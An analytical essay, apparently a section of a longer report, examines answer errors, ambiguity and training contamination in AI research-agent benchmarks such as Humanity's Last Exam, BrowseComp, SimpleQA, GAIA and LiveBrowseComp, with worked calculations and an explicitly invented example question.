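### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's contributors also had to write unambiguous questions, and graduate-level reviewers checked them. But the selection method made errors more likely. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the paper by Phan and colleagues, contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and a question went forward only if the models failed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

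A question with a wrong reference answer easily passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions, contributors had given wrong reference answers for 5% of them, and the models never gave those wrong answers. All 3,500 bad questions would pass, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers.

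Reviewers could easily miss errors in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers did not require a full accuracy check. After a public bug bounty, Phan and colleagues removed the correctly reported errors and finalised the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

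Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) still contained many errors. FutureHouse, which builds research agents for science, used experts and AI tools to check the biology and chemistry questions and concluded that the published literature contradicts about 29% of the answers. HLE's organisers later ran their own check and estimated 18%, or 25% under rules closer to FutureHouse's.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, several models attempted it eight times each, and another group of experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689 for lack of evidence or expertise.

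More than 27% of HLE is sound, because many of the revisions concern the written explanation that accompanies an answer, which has no effect on scores. Zhai and colleagues don't emphasise how many questions had a changed wording or reference answer, but their results allow an estimate. Correcting these questions raised GPT-5.2's score by 38.0 points on those questions and by 9.95 points on all text questions together, so the corrected questions must be about 26% of all text questions. The scores of five of the seven models in their results table give almost exactly the same share, and those of the other two give 24% and 29%.

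Most of the faulty answers were wrong rather than ambiguous, with outright errors making up about 70% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. But the two kinds of fault can be hard to tell apart. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. It asks what share of proposals the target will accept if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two roles use slightly different computations on the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer familiar with real systems could defend the original answer, so the fault may be that the question didn't specify whether it meant theory or practice.

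On the faulty questions as first published, the models scored between 8% and 20%. After the corrections they scored between 43% and 52%, and every model did better on these questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. One would expect this if many of the questions were never especially hard and got into HLE only because their answers were wrong. Another possible explanation is that Zhai and colleagues used models to propose and check corrections, which may have shifted the new answers towards typical model outputs. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested, but the gains are similar for models from other companies.

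### Audits of BrowseComp, and what they can miss

BrowseComp's questions describe a person or thing through a list of clues, and more than one answer may fit them all. *Bathys* gives the example of a question that asks for an actor born in the 1950s who married between 1975 and 1985, has two children "as of 2023", and "went to a school" founded in the 1940s. The question also gives date ranges for the birth and marriage of the actor's father. The reference answer is Rishi Kapoor, a star of Hindi films. But the American actor Matthew Modine fits too, because he attended the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, a school that opened in 1949. If anything, Modine fits the clue about 2023 better, since Kapoor died in 2020.

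The *Bathys* team counted Modine as correct in its own results, but the next team may well count him as wrong. One question in 1,266 barely changes a score. If every team makes its own private corrections, though, their scores gradually stop being comparable.

Chen and colleagues found a question with no correct answer while building BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. The question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are two people with the same name.

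*FineVerify* (2026) comes closest to giving an error rate. It introduces a search agent that checks a proposed answer against each part of the question separately. The agent flagged likely errors in a set of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and people confirmed errors in 10 of the questions (5%). This is a minimum, because the agent will have missed some errors. When the researchers let the agent keep searching after it had found a good answer, for some questions it found several that met every condition. In one case, a football player had previously belonged to more than one team, and the researchers revised the reference answer.

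Most audits of reference answers begin with cases where a capable model disagrees with the reference answer. This saves a lot of work because errors cluster there, but it leaves the overall error rate unknown. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own corrections to a benchmark of questions about long documents. The auditors also left about 95 questions unchanged because they couldn't prove the reference answer wrong, even though a capable system disagreed with it.

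Starting from failures also biases the correction in one direction. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 150 agent runs, all originally scored as failures, so it could only find successes that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. In a question benchmark, an audit like this misses cases where the agent gives the same wrong answer as the key. Nobody examines those questions, and the agent keeps its points. The method therefore guarantees part of the rise in scores after such an audit. Auditing a random sample of all questions, including those the models got "right", avoids this but takes far more expert time for each error found.

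### Why errors matter more near the top

If a benchmark's error rate stays the same while agents improve, the errors take up a growing share of what is left to get wrong. Let *b* be the share of faulty questions and *a* the agent's accuracy on the sound ones, and suppose the agent never matches a faulty reference answer. The share of its apparent failures that are really the benchmark's fault is then:

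b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − a))

With the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, and the 12% that Haas and colleagues removed from their subset, this gives:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Benchmark's share of failures, 3% faulty | Benchmark's share of failures, 12% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 21% |
| 90% | 24% | 58% |
| 97% | 51% | 82% |
| 99% | 76% | 93% |

If an agent answers 99% of sound questions correctly but 3% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, about three out of four answers marked wrong are not the agent's mistakes. This already matters for SimpleQA, because Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools score almost perfectly on their cleaned version.

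Faulty questions also distort comparisons between agents. If two agents get 97% and 99% of the sound questions right, and neither matches any faulty answers, they will score 94.1% and 96.0% on a test with 3% faulty questions. If the weaker agent happens to match a third of the faulty answers and the stronger one matches none, the gap shrinks from about two points to about one.

Under the same assumptions, an agent that scores above 97% must be matching some of the faulty answers, which is not a sign of good research. It may have relied on the same mistaken page as the question's writer or seen the answer key.

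Errors in HLE's questions matter well before scores approach 100%. *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*, by ddxgz, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57.9% with tools. Suppose that 26% of the questions are faulty and that the model matches the published answer on 20% of those, as its predecessor Opus 4.6 did without tools. Its accuracy on the sound questions would then be about 71%, so it would fail about three in ten of them rather than the four in ten that the reported score suggests.

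### The limits of agreement

All of these checks rely to some degree on people reaching the same answer separately. Comparing their answers is a good way to catch independent mistakes. Two people who misread a table will rarely misread it in the same way, so their answers will differ and prompt a second look. The comparison doesn't catch a mistake that both people took from the same source.

People who look up the same obscure fact tend to enter similar searches in the same search engine and open the same page near the top of the results. If that page is wrong, they agree on the wrong answer. This risk is particularly high for SimpleQA, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions. Requiring a second source from a different domain helps only if that source is independent of the first, and many sites copy from Wikipedia.

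One of the sample questions that Haas and colleagues print from SimpleQA Verified has the wrong reference answer. It asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, but the reference answer, 33.7738, is the city's longitude. Lilongwe lies about 14 degrees south of the equator. The error got past SimpleQA's two trainers and a later review that used search-equipped models and manual checks. The question also gained an accepted range of 33.7586 to 33.8022, which excludes the correct latitude, so an agent that answers correctly loses the point.

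The GAIA question about *H. pylori* and acne is a milder case. Its writer and the second annotator presumably both found the same record and stopped searching, so their agreement on the answer could not reveal the mismatched dates.

Agreement is also a fairly weak test for ambiguity. Suppose four out of five careful readers would understand a question as its author did, and the fifth would reach a different answer. The chance that two randomly chosen checkers both agree with the author is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so most questions with this fault would pass. If nine out of ten readers agreed with the author, 81% would pass. More checkers would help, but each one adds to the cost of every question, including the unambiguous ones.

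It is probably better to ask the checker to look for a second answer, or for a source that contradicts the first, as *FineVerify* does in its continued search. Someone who only has to answer the question will stop at the first answer that fits, and is much less likely to find Lennon's other Rolls-Royce exhibition. If a fact has an original record, such as a register or a map, checking that record is more useful than a third opinion based on an encyclopedia.

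### Questions that real users would ask

People's questions are rarely as precise as those in a benchmark. Someone who wants to know about butterfat in ice cream doesn't normally specify which year's version of the Wikipedia article to use or how many decimal places to give. A benchmark made entirely of precise questions may favour agents that follow precise instructions over those that can work out what a person wants.

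Mialon and colleagues concede that some of GAIA's questions seem unnatural, but argue that without the details these questions would have more than one correct answer. They write that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or relying on the most trustworthy one. They consider both behaviours hard to grade for factual accuracy and leave them for future work.

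The reply justifies GAIA's design as a test of finding facts, but it doesn't show that agents that succeed on precise questions will also succeed on vague ones. There is reason to doubt that they will. An agent that always commits to a single answer does well on GAIA, but if a user asked where the Obamas met, it might name the city when the user wanted the name of the law firm.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes a deliberately vague version of BrowseComp-Plus that tests how agents handle ambiguous requests. A language model split each of 830 questions into clues, then wrote an opening request that gives only two weak clues and says the user remembers a few more details. The agent can ask a simulated user for the rest, but each question counts against a limited budget. To confirm that an opening was ambiguous, the model had to find at least one other person or thing that fitted it, and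 699 items passed. The full question and its reference answer stay the same, so grading is no harder than before.

The same model wrote and checked these openings, and it treated a candidate as fitting whenever the documents didn't rule it out, so some openings are probably less ambiguous than they appear. The simulated user also has a complete description, with between 2 and 20 hidden clues that lead to one answer, which many real users lack. Someone who asks for the best source on Nixon's naval career may not have decided what "best" means, so there may be no existing reference answer for follow-up questions to uncover. Grading a response to such a request takes a person or written criteria, and the people who apply them will sometimes disagree.

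## Answers that are not already written out online

GAIA's question writers had to make sure that an answer "does not exist on the internet in plain text". Nobody can follow that instruction literally, because millions of pages contain "90", the answer to the question about *H. pylori*, and millions contain "Saint Petersburg", the answer to the one about Vietnamese moths.

The rule makes more sense if we separate three things that can be online:

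- The underlying facts have to be online, because otherwise no agent could work out the answer.
- The answer, as a bare name or number, will often be online too. That does no harm if nothing on the page connects it with the question.
- The question and its answer together on one page ruin the item, because an agent that finds the page can copy the answer without doing any research.

The rule is most useful if it means that nobody could work out the answer to the question from any single page alone. This is stricter than ruling out posted copies of the question, which mostly appear after a benchmark's release.

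Some of GAIA's own samples don't meet the stricter standard. Mialon and colleagues show GPT-4 answering the moth question after a single search, because a catalogue's title mentions that the specimens are in St. Petersburg. The *H. pylori* question needs only the trial's registry entry. Both are fair questions for an easy level, but they test whether an agent can look something up rather than combine information.

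### Answers that combine several sources

Question writers can keep an answer off any single page by making the agent combine facts or calculate a result. The answer to GAIA's butterfat question, +4.6, is the difference between two figures, and nobody had a reason to publish that difference before the question existed.

*LakeQA*, a benchmark built on Wikipedia and US government data, takes this much further. Its annotators write a chain of small questions in which each answer is needed for the next question, then merge the chain into one. In one example, the agent has to:

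1. List the neighbourhoods that border Clinton Hill in Brooklyn.
2. Find the elementary schools in them.
3. Keep the schools with an average class size of at most 10 between 2008 and 2011.
4. Pick the one with the fewest violent incidents.

The school's name is presumably on many pages, but a page that singles it out for these reasons is very unlikely.

A question's wording can still reveal its sources. New York's data on school violence is in a file whose name includes "vadir," an acronym for the city's incident reports. The annotators write "violent incidents in New York City public schools" instead of the acronym, so that an agent can't find the file by searching for a word from the question.

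A long chain can also contain a shortcut. *LakeQA*'s annotation guide warns about questions such as one asking for the African American first lady married to the president born in Hawaii. Only one first lady has been African American, so an agent can skip the step about the president. A question may therefore require fewer steps than its writer logged, and an extra clue can make the question easier.

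Calculated answers are harder to find online, but some are easy to guess and others depend on a live service. If the answer is a count between 0 and 10, an agent guessing at random will be right about one time in eleven. Chen and colleagues removed 42 BrowseComp questions that relied on Google Maps distances when they built BrowseComp-Plus, in which agents search a fixed corpus (a frozen collection of documents) instead of the live web. Documents rarely give the distance between two arbitrary places, so these distances are hard to look up but also hard to include in a fixed corpus.

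### Questions built backwards

BrowseComp's writers instead started with a known answer and wrote a set of clues that seemed to fit nothing else. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* quotes a question that asks for a short-lived television series from the 1990s. Its cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father was a law enforcement officer for more than three decades. The series may well have a Wikipedia article, but it is unlikely to mention the father's career, and none of the clues makes a good search term.

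According to *LakeQA*, a draft then had to get through three checks:

- Up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer.
- Existing models failed to answer it. These included ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent.
- Another person could not find the answer within ten minutes. If somebody did, the writer added criteria to make the question harder.

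All three checks test difficulty, and none tests whether a question has a second correct answer. Requiring models to fail may even have let in some faulty questions, as it did in HLE.

An answer is easy to check when the question was built backwards from it. In *Bathys*, Chen and colleagues illustrate this structure by asking for the release year of a film whose cast includes the actors who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job*. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, and the film is *The Dark Knight Rises*, from 2012. Someone who already has the right title only needs to look at one cast list. But any two of the actors share several films. Hardy and Caine were both in *Inception*, for example, so an agent that ignores Oldman may answer 2010.

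*FineVerify* illustrates how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. GPT-5-mini answered 49.5% of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in a single attempt. When at least one of its four attempts was correct, the same model picked a correct answer 99.2% of the time by checking the candidates clue by clue. However, choosing among at most four candidates is a much smaller task than searching the web.

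Proving that no other answer fits is far harder, because it means ruling out every other candidate. Suppose there are *N* other candidates and each of *k* clues fits a share *p* of them, independently of the other clues. The expected number of other candidates that fit every clue is:

N × p^k

If a question has 10,000 candidate answers and each clue independently fits one in ten, three clues leave about ten other matching answers on average, four leave about one, and five leave about 0.1, which means about a 10% chance that at least one other answer fits. Real clues are rarely independent. In the BrowseComp question that fits both Rishi Kapoor and Matthew Modine, for example, the clue about when the actor married excludes fewer candidates than it seems to, because many people born in the 1950s married between 1975 and 1985.

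Developers of newer benchmarks use AI agents to look for rival answers. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark, started with 480 draft questions, of which annotators removed 76 as too easy. Several AI systems then answered the remaining 404, and people checked whether any answers that differed from the reference answer also met all the conditions. This eliminated another 115 questions, or 28% of the 404, and left 289. The writers all had at least a master's degree and were trying to write questions with only one answer, so the high rate suggests that care alone doesn't prevent ambiguity.

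*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a set of 335 questions that depend on recent events. To look for alternative answers, four models with search each attempt every question eight times. People check all the resulting candidates, and a question is removed if any alternative is valid. *LiveBrowseComp* still concedes that "absolute uniqueness cannot be guaranteed". This check can only find alternatives that at least one model produces, and a question that makes its intended answer hard to find will often make the alternatives hard to find too.

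### What a failed search shows

Mialon and colleagues typed GAIA's questions into a search engine and checked whether a person could deduce the answer from the first page of results. A person could do so for 7.4% of the 146 Level 1 questions, or about 11, and for none of the 320 at Levels 2 and 3.

The result shows that pasting a GAIA question into a search engine in 2023 was almost useless, but not that the answers were hard to find. Human annotators, who could rephrase their searches and open pages, answered 94% of the valid Level 1 questions correctly in about seven minutes each. A full question is often a poor search query, and the page with the answer may be one click away from the results.

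A search test also can't detect what a model already knows. GPT-4 without tools scored 9.1% at Level 1 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 13.0%, both higher than the search engine's score. According to Mialon and colleagues, when GPT-4 correctly answered questions that people had answered by browsing, it was mostly because it had memorised the facts.

Later benchmarks made a failed search a condition for including a question:

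| Benchmark | Searches that must not reveal the answer | Time in which another person must not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Up to five simple searches | 10 minutes |
| BrowseComp-ZH | Three sets of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, first page of results | 10 minutes |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | The question or a simple rewording, first three pages of results | 30 minutes, with three people trying |

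Even the strictest of these tests involves much less work than an agent can do. A writer for BrowseComp-ZH runs nine searches, while *LiveBrowseComp* allows agents up to 250 steps per question. The tests are good at removing questions that need no research, but they are a poor measure of how hard the remaining ones are.

These checks also go out of date. A search result applies to one search engine on one day, and a new page or a change in ranking can bring the answer to the top. Some search engines now write an answer above the links, so repeating the GAIA test today would probably give a higher score even if none of the underlying pages had changed. Checks that models fail a question go out of date even faster. BrowseComp kept only questions that the models of early 2025 got wrong, and by 2026 GPT-5.5 had a reported score of 84.4%.

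### K-BrowseComp

*K-BrowseComp* combines most of these methods and has unusually detailed rules. Its main part has 300 questions about Korean subjects, written by people and verified by the benchmark's authors. Each question must have a single, stable answer, and must include a reference date if it involves a time-sensitive fact. It must also use at least four reasoning steps or four independent constraints. All the evidence must be in text on public pages, which rules out PDFs, spreadsheets and sites that require a login.

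One rule is that the answer should not be the title of a page, such as a Wikipedia article or a profile, if that page would reveal it without the intended reasoning. One sample question starts from a poem in a 2018 mock university entrance exam and asks for the 13th poem in the tenth collection the poet published in their lifetime. A poem can be listed in a book's contents online without having its own page, so an agent has to identify the poet and the book first.

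Writers were not allowed to use language models to write or revise questions, although the instructions encouraged them to test the difficulty of their drafts on models with web access. An experiment with agent-written questions suggests why the ban is sensible. When an agent was simply told to write questions, leading models could solve them or they were badly defined. More detailed instructions, with repeated testing and revision, produced 268 candidates, of which 100 passed all the filters. For most of the 168 rejected questions, the answer came up directly in a search. The 100 that passed form a separate synthetic set with its own score.

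The human-written questions are very hard for people. Four Korean speakers attempted 30 of them without help from language models and solved one. Each question was given to one person for 30 minutes. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same 30. On 30 synthetic questions, the people solved eight and GPT-5.5 solved 11, so the synthetic questions were easier for people even though they had been filtered to be hard for models. These samples are small, but when people solve only 3% of the human-written questions, their success can't confirm that those questions are sound, and the writers' evidence has to be used instead.

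GPT-5.5 scored 45.7% on all 300 *K-BrowseComp* questions, far below its reported BrowseComp score. The limit of ten searches per question may explain some of the gap. But doubling the limit for two weaker models on a sample of 100 questions changed their scores by only −1 and +4 points, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

### An invented example

Suppose a writer wants to ask about a lighthouse museum on the island of Orvesay. The island, the museum and all the figures below are invented. The question goes through five versions:

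1. "How many people visit the Orvesay Lighthouse Museum each year?" The museum's home page advertises 18,000 visitors a year, so one search is enough. The number also changes from year to year.
2. "How many people visited the Orvesay Lighthouse Museum in 2016?" Adding the year makes the answer much more stable. However, the annual report lists 16,110 paid admissions and 2,130 free school visits, so a careful reader could defend either 16,110 or the total of 18,240.
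3. "According to its annual report for 2016, how many paid admissions did the Orvesay Lighthouse Museum have?" The only correct answer is now 16,110, and a later recount can't change what the report said. But the extra detail leads straight to the report, and that one document answers the question.
4. "According to its annual reports, how many more paid admissions did the Orvesay Lighthouse Museum have in the year the island's ferry started running in winter than in the year before?" The writer has in mind 2016, when a daily winter service began. The museum had 14,870 paid admissions in 2015, so the answer is 1,240. Unfortunately, the ferry had already run on winter weekends since 2014, so a different pair of years is also defensible.
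5. "According to its annual reports, how many more paid admissions did the Orvesay Lighthouse Museum have in the year the island's ferry started a daily winter service than in the year before?" This leaves only 1,240.

The writer still has to check that the 2016 report doesn't mention an increase of 1,240. If it does, a single page again contains the answer, although an agent would need the ferry's history to know which report to open.

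The answer to the last version is harder to find, but the question now depends on three documents instead of one. If each document has a 3% chance of being lost each year, the question's chance of lasting three years falls from 91% to 76%.

The writer could also remove the museum's name, as BrowseComp's writers would. "A museum in a former lighthouse on an island with fewer than 500 residents" is hard to search for, but it may describe several museums. Adding that the lighthouse was first lit on 3 May 1854 would exclude the others, but anyone could then search for the date. "First lit in the 1850s" would be harder to search for but might again fit more than one museum.

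### Choosing between the requirements

Real questions show the same conflicts. In *Bathys*, Chen and colleagues replace exact dates and places with broader ranges to make their training questions harder to search, then have to check again that only one answer fits. One of the two sample questions that Zhou and colleagues print asks for a television drama whose leading actress has a "current husband" from Huzhou. Leaving out his name makes the clue harder to search for, but a divorce could make the clue false. The correct answer would still be the same drama, but an agent that checked every clue might reject it.

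Recent facts are less likely to be in a model's memory but more likely to change. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore leaves out box-office totals, live league standings and chart positions. The conflict between avoiding memorized answers and keeping answers stable may also help explain why fewer of GAIA's Level 3 questions were valid as written.

When a writer can't satisfy all three requirements, it is probably best to accept an answer that is easier to find. A question that an agent can answer with its first search still measures a simple skill correctly. If the question is ambiguous or out of date, an agent can do everything right and still be marked wrong. This doesn't justify using questions that already appear online with their answers. Strong agents will also soon get every easy question right, and their scores will then no longer show which is better.

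## Answers a model remembers from training

An agent can benefit from a posted answer without opening the page during the test. Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, so the answer may already be in the model's training data. Training contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in that data. A model can also answer correctly without contamination, because its training data included other text about the subject.

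### Four kinds of exposure

The answer to SimpleQA's World Cup question is Wout Weghorst. A model could have learned this from several kinds of text:

| Text in the training data | Training contamination? | Does a correct answer show that the model knows such facts? | Does it show that the agent can find such facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question with its answer | Yes | No | No |
| A paraphrase or translation, with the answer | Yes | No | No |
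| The source passage, such as the match report the question writer used | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary coverage of the match | No | Yes | No |

SimpleQA is meant to test a model's factual knowledge, so a model that learned from match reports that Weghorst scored should get credit for that answer. A model that memorised the benchmark question has also learned the fact. But SimpleQA's facts matter mainly as a sample of many others, and a model trained on the sample will do better on it than on the rest.

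BrowseComp is meant to test whether an agent can find a fact. An agent that already knows the answer from training hasn't cheated, and a user would be happy with the result. But the point it earns is weak evidence of how it will do on a fact it doesn't know.

Training on the passage a question was written from is a borderline case of contamination. Developers can't reasonably leave Wikipedia out of their training data just because question writers use it. But if a developer deliberately trained a model on the pages that contain a benchmark's answers, the score would be as misleading as if the questions had leaked.

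### Paraphrases and partial recall

Developers usually try to remove benchmark questions from their training data, but their filters mostly detect matching wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that would teach a model to solve a test item even though the wording differs. They found such examples for every task in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these examples.

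The same search also showed that a dataset for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, contained word for word at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the models had not seen. With a realistic share of reworded questions, about 4 in 10,000 training examples, the gain on unseen questions was still 10 to 11 points.

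Training on a leaked factual question probably helps a model less with other questions than training on a leaked puzzle does, because puzzles share a method. Knowing that Weghorst scored doesn't help with a question about Annie Jump Cannon's stars, so a leaked factual question should mostly improve the model's answer to that same question. Training on many BrowseComp questions could still teach an agent habits that suit BrowseComp, such as which kinds of clue to search for first.

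A model doesn't always remember answers that were in its training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model trained on three full copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks, mixed with 10,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on just the clean examples. On the 2025 questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition, it scored only 40%.

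### How questions get into training data

The most obvious way for answers to enter training data is through a copy of the dataset. Researchers usually post their benchmarks on sites such as Hugging Face, where a crawler can collect them, and other people repost them. Answers can also come from papers, many of which print sample questions with their answers, as GAIA's did. *LiveBrowseComp* prints two of its questions with answers, and a third in its description of the annotators' work.

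Logs of agent runs can also contain benchmark questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* published the logs of 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, with 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls. Such logs let outsiders check the results, but posting them in readable form creates another copy of the questions, often with the right answers. According to *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent public pages, so a crawler can later collect traces of an agent's searches.

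*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also mentions fragments of solutions, discussion threads and the outputs of other models. These may point to an answer even after a filter has removed the original question.

Some developers use benchmark questions as examples for writing new training tasks. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent trained on synthetic questions in the style of BrowseComp-Plus. A language model wrote them after being given four real questions from a 600-question validation set and ten documents from the benchmark's corpus. The KARL team then removed questions whose answers matched one in the validation set and questions that its filter flagged as paraphrases of evaluation questions. The filter did catch paraphrases, so this method can accidentally reproduce evaluation questions.

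Models are now also trained on recorded agent runs. *TrajLong* (2026) checks these runs for overlap with benchmarks in wording and meaning, and discards the whole run if any part matches. *WebAggregator* (2025) uses a weaker check. It compares 100,000 random pairs, each made up of one training question and one GAIA question, and reports negligible overlap. If there were 10,000 training questions and 466 GAIA questions, that sample would cover about 2% of all pairs. If ten of the training questions were copied from GAIA, the chance of finding even one of them would be only about one in five.

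### Answering BrowseComp without tools

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examines how much search agents rely on what they already know. It first tests six models without any tools on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, HLE and GAIA. The prompt told the models to use only their own knowledge, commit to a candidate that fits most of the clues, and guess when uncertain. Each model had four attempts per question and passed if at least one was correct.

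On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 passed 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 20.4%. Kimi K2.6 passed 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH. The average across all models and benchmarks was 38.9%.

The 44.5% isn't directly comparable with ordinary BrowseComp scores, which count a single attempt. MiniMax's accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it got each of the solved questions right only once in four attempts, to 44.5%, if it got them right every time. The models also worked under different conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had its reasoning mode switched off, which may explain part of its low score.

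*REDSearcher* (2026) recommends comparing an agent's scores with and without tools, and treats the gain as a better measure of search skill than the final score. By that measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far ahead of MiniMax M2.5, with a gain of 49.4 points on BrowseComp compared with 28.5. But the measure puts models that can answer many questions without tools at a disadvantage, since a model that starts at 44.5% can gain at most 55.5 points.

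### Searching when the evidence is gone

The next experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed corpus and labels showing which documents support each answer. The researchers removed all the supporting documents and left the irrelevant ones, plus "hard negatives" that look relevant but don't help. The agents could search as usual but couldn't find support for the right answer.

All six models did worse than they had without tools. The average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses, and struggle when they find no confirmation. They call this "intrinsic knowledge dependence".

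The result fits that explanation, but the experiment changed more than the evidence. The closed-book prompt encouraged guessing, whereas the default search prompt asked for rigorous research with cross-checked sources. The hard negatives also gave the agents plausible wrong answers to choose from. Sticking to an unsupported guess would have earned more points here, but it isn't clearly better research, because a careful researcher who finds no support for a hunch should become less sure of it.

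### Where the search queries come from

The researchers then traced the key information in each query to the place where it first appeared. They attributed the query to the search if that information appeared in a retrieved document before the model produced it, and to the model if it appeared first in the model's own reasoning. More than half of every model's queries originated in its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

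After an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model tested.

Searching for its own ideas may not be a weakness in an agent, although ignoring good evidence clearly is. BrowseComp's clues make poor search terms, so anyone trying to solve a question has to come up with candidates. An agent may also infer something from a page that the page doesn't mention, then search for it. This counts as the model's idea even though the page prompted it.

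*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats prior knowledge as part of expert search. Its system predicts which terms a relevant document will contain, then sends a single query without reading any results first. On 232 questions derived from BrowseComp, with English Wikipedia as the corpus, it found more of the right pages than agents that could browse for up to 100 turns. But the prompt forbids the model to guess the answer itself, because a guess would steer the search towards one candidate. The count of model-originated queries in *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't distinguish between knowing a subject's vocabulary, which is a search skill, and knowing the answer, which makes the search partly unnecessary.

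### Questions about the previous 90 days

LiveBrowseComp's own questions are meant to require facts that models don't already know. All 335 start from recent records in six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. Filters removed famous events because models can learn about them quickly through later training. Every question needs at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. To enforce this, reviewers looked for an older page that could replace each recent one, and dropped the question if every recent page could be replaced.

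A question with a recent clue can still have an older answer. One sample question uses a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 as a clue to an earlier vulnerability, and the answer is the year of the earlier one, 2020. Another asks for software with a newly reported vulnerability, but its other clues describe the product's name and its Canadian developer. A model that knows the product, WorkTime, could guess the answer without having read about the vulnerability.

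Such guesses rarely worked, and every model tested scored below 2% without tools. On BrowseComp questions, the nine models in this comparison had scored between 11% and 44.5%, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*.

With search, eleven models scored 28.0% to 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp and 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a drop of 25 to 40 points in its abstract, but the drops for individual models range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0.

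The models' rankings also changed. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. Most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last of the eleven models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The published scores of the other ten models give a correlation of about 0.92, so BrowseComp still predicts their order well.

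### Does memory explain the drop?

The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of remembered answers. A rough calculation can test this. Suppose an agent remembers a share *k* of the answers and finds a share *s* of the rest by searching. Its score is then:

S = k + (1 − k)s

Solving for *s* gives (S − k) / (1 − k), the expected score on equally hard questions whose answers the agent doesn't know. The table uses the closed-book scores on BrowseComp-Plus for *k*. Because models had four attempts at each question, those scores overstate what a model remembers in one attempt, so the expected scores are low estimates.

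| Model | Closed-book (%) | BrowseComp with search (%) | Expected without remembered answers (%) | LiveBrowseComp with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 47.9 | 28.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 58.3 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 49.5 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 50.2 | 38.3 |

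The loss of remembered answers could explain the whole drop for MiniMax M2.5. The other five models scored 12 to 24 points lower than that loss would predict, so something else must have contributed.

A model that doesn't know the answer may still recognise a person or place halfway through the chain of facts that leads to it, which shortens the search. Questions that a model can't answer from memory may also be harder to answer by searching, because obscure facts tend to appear on fewer pages.

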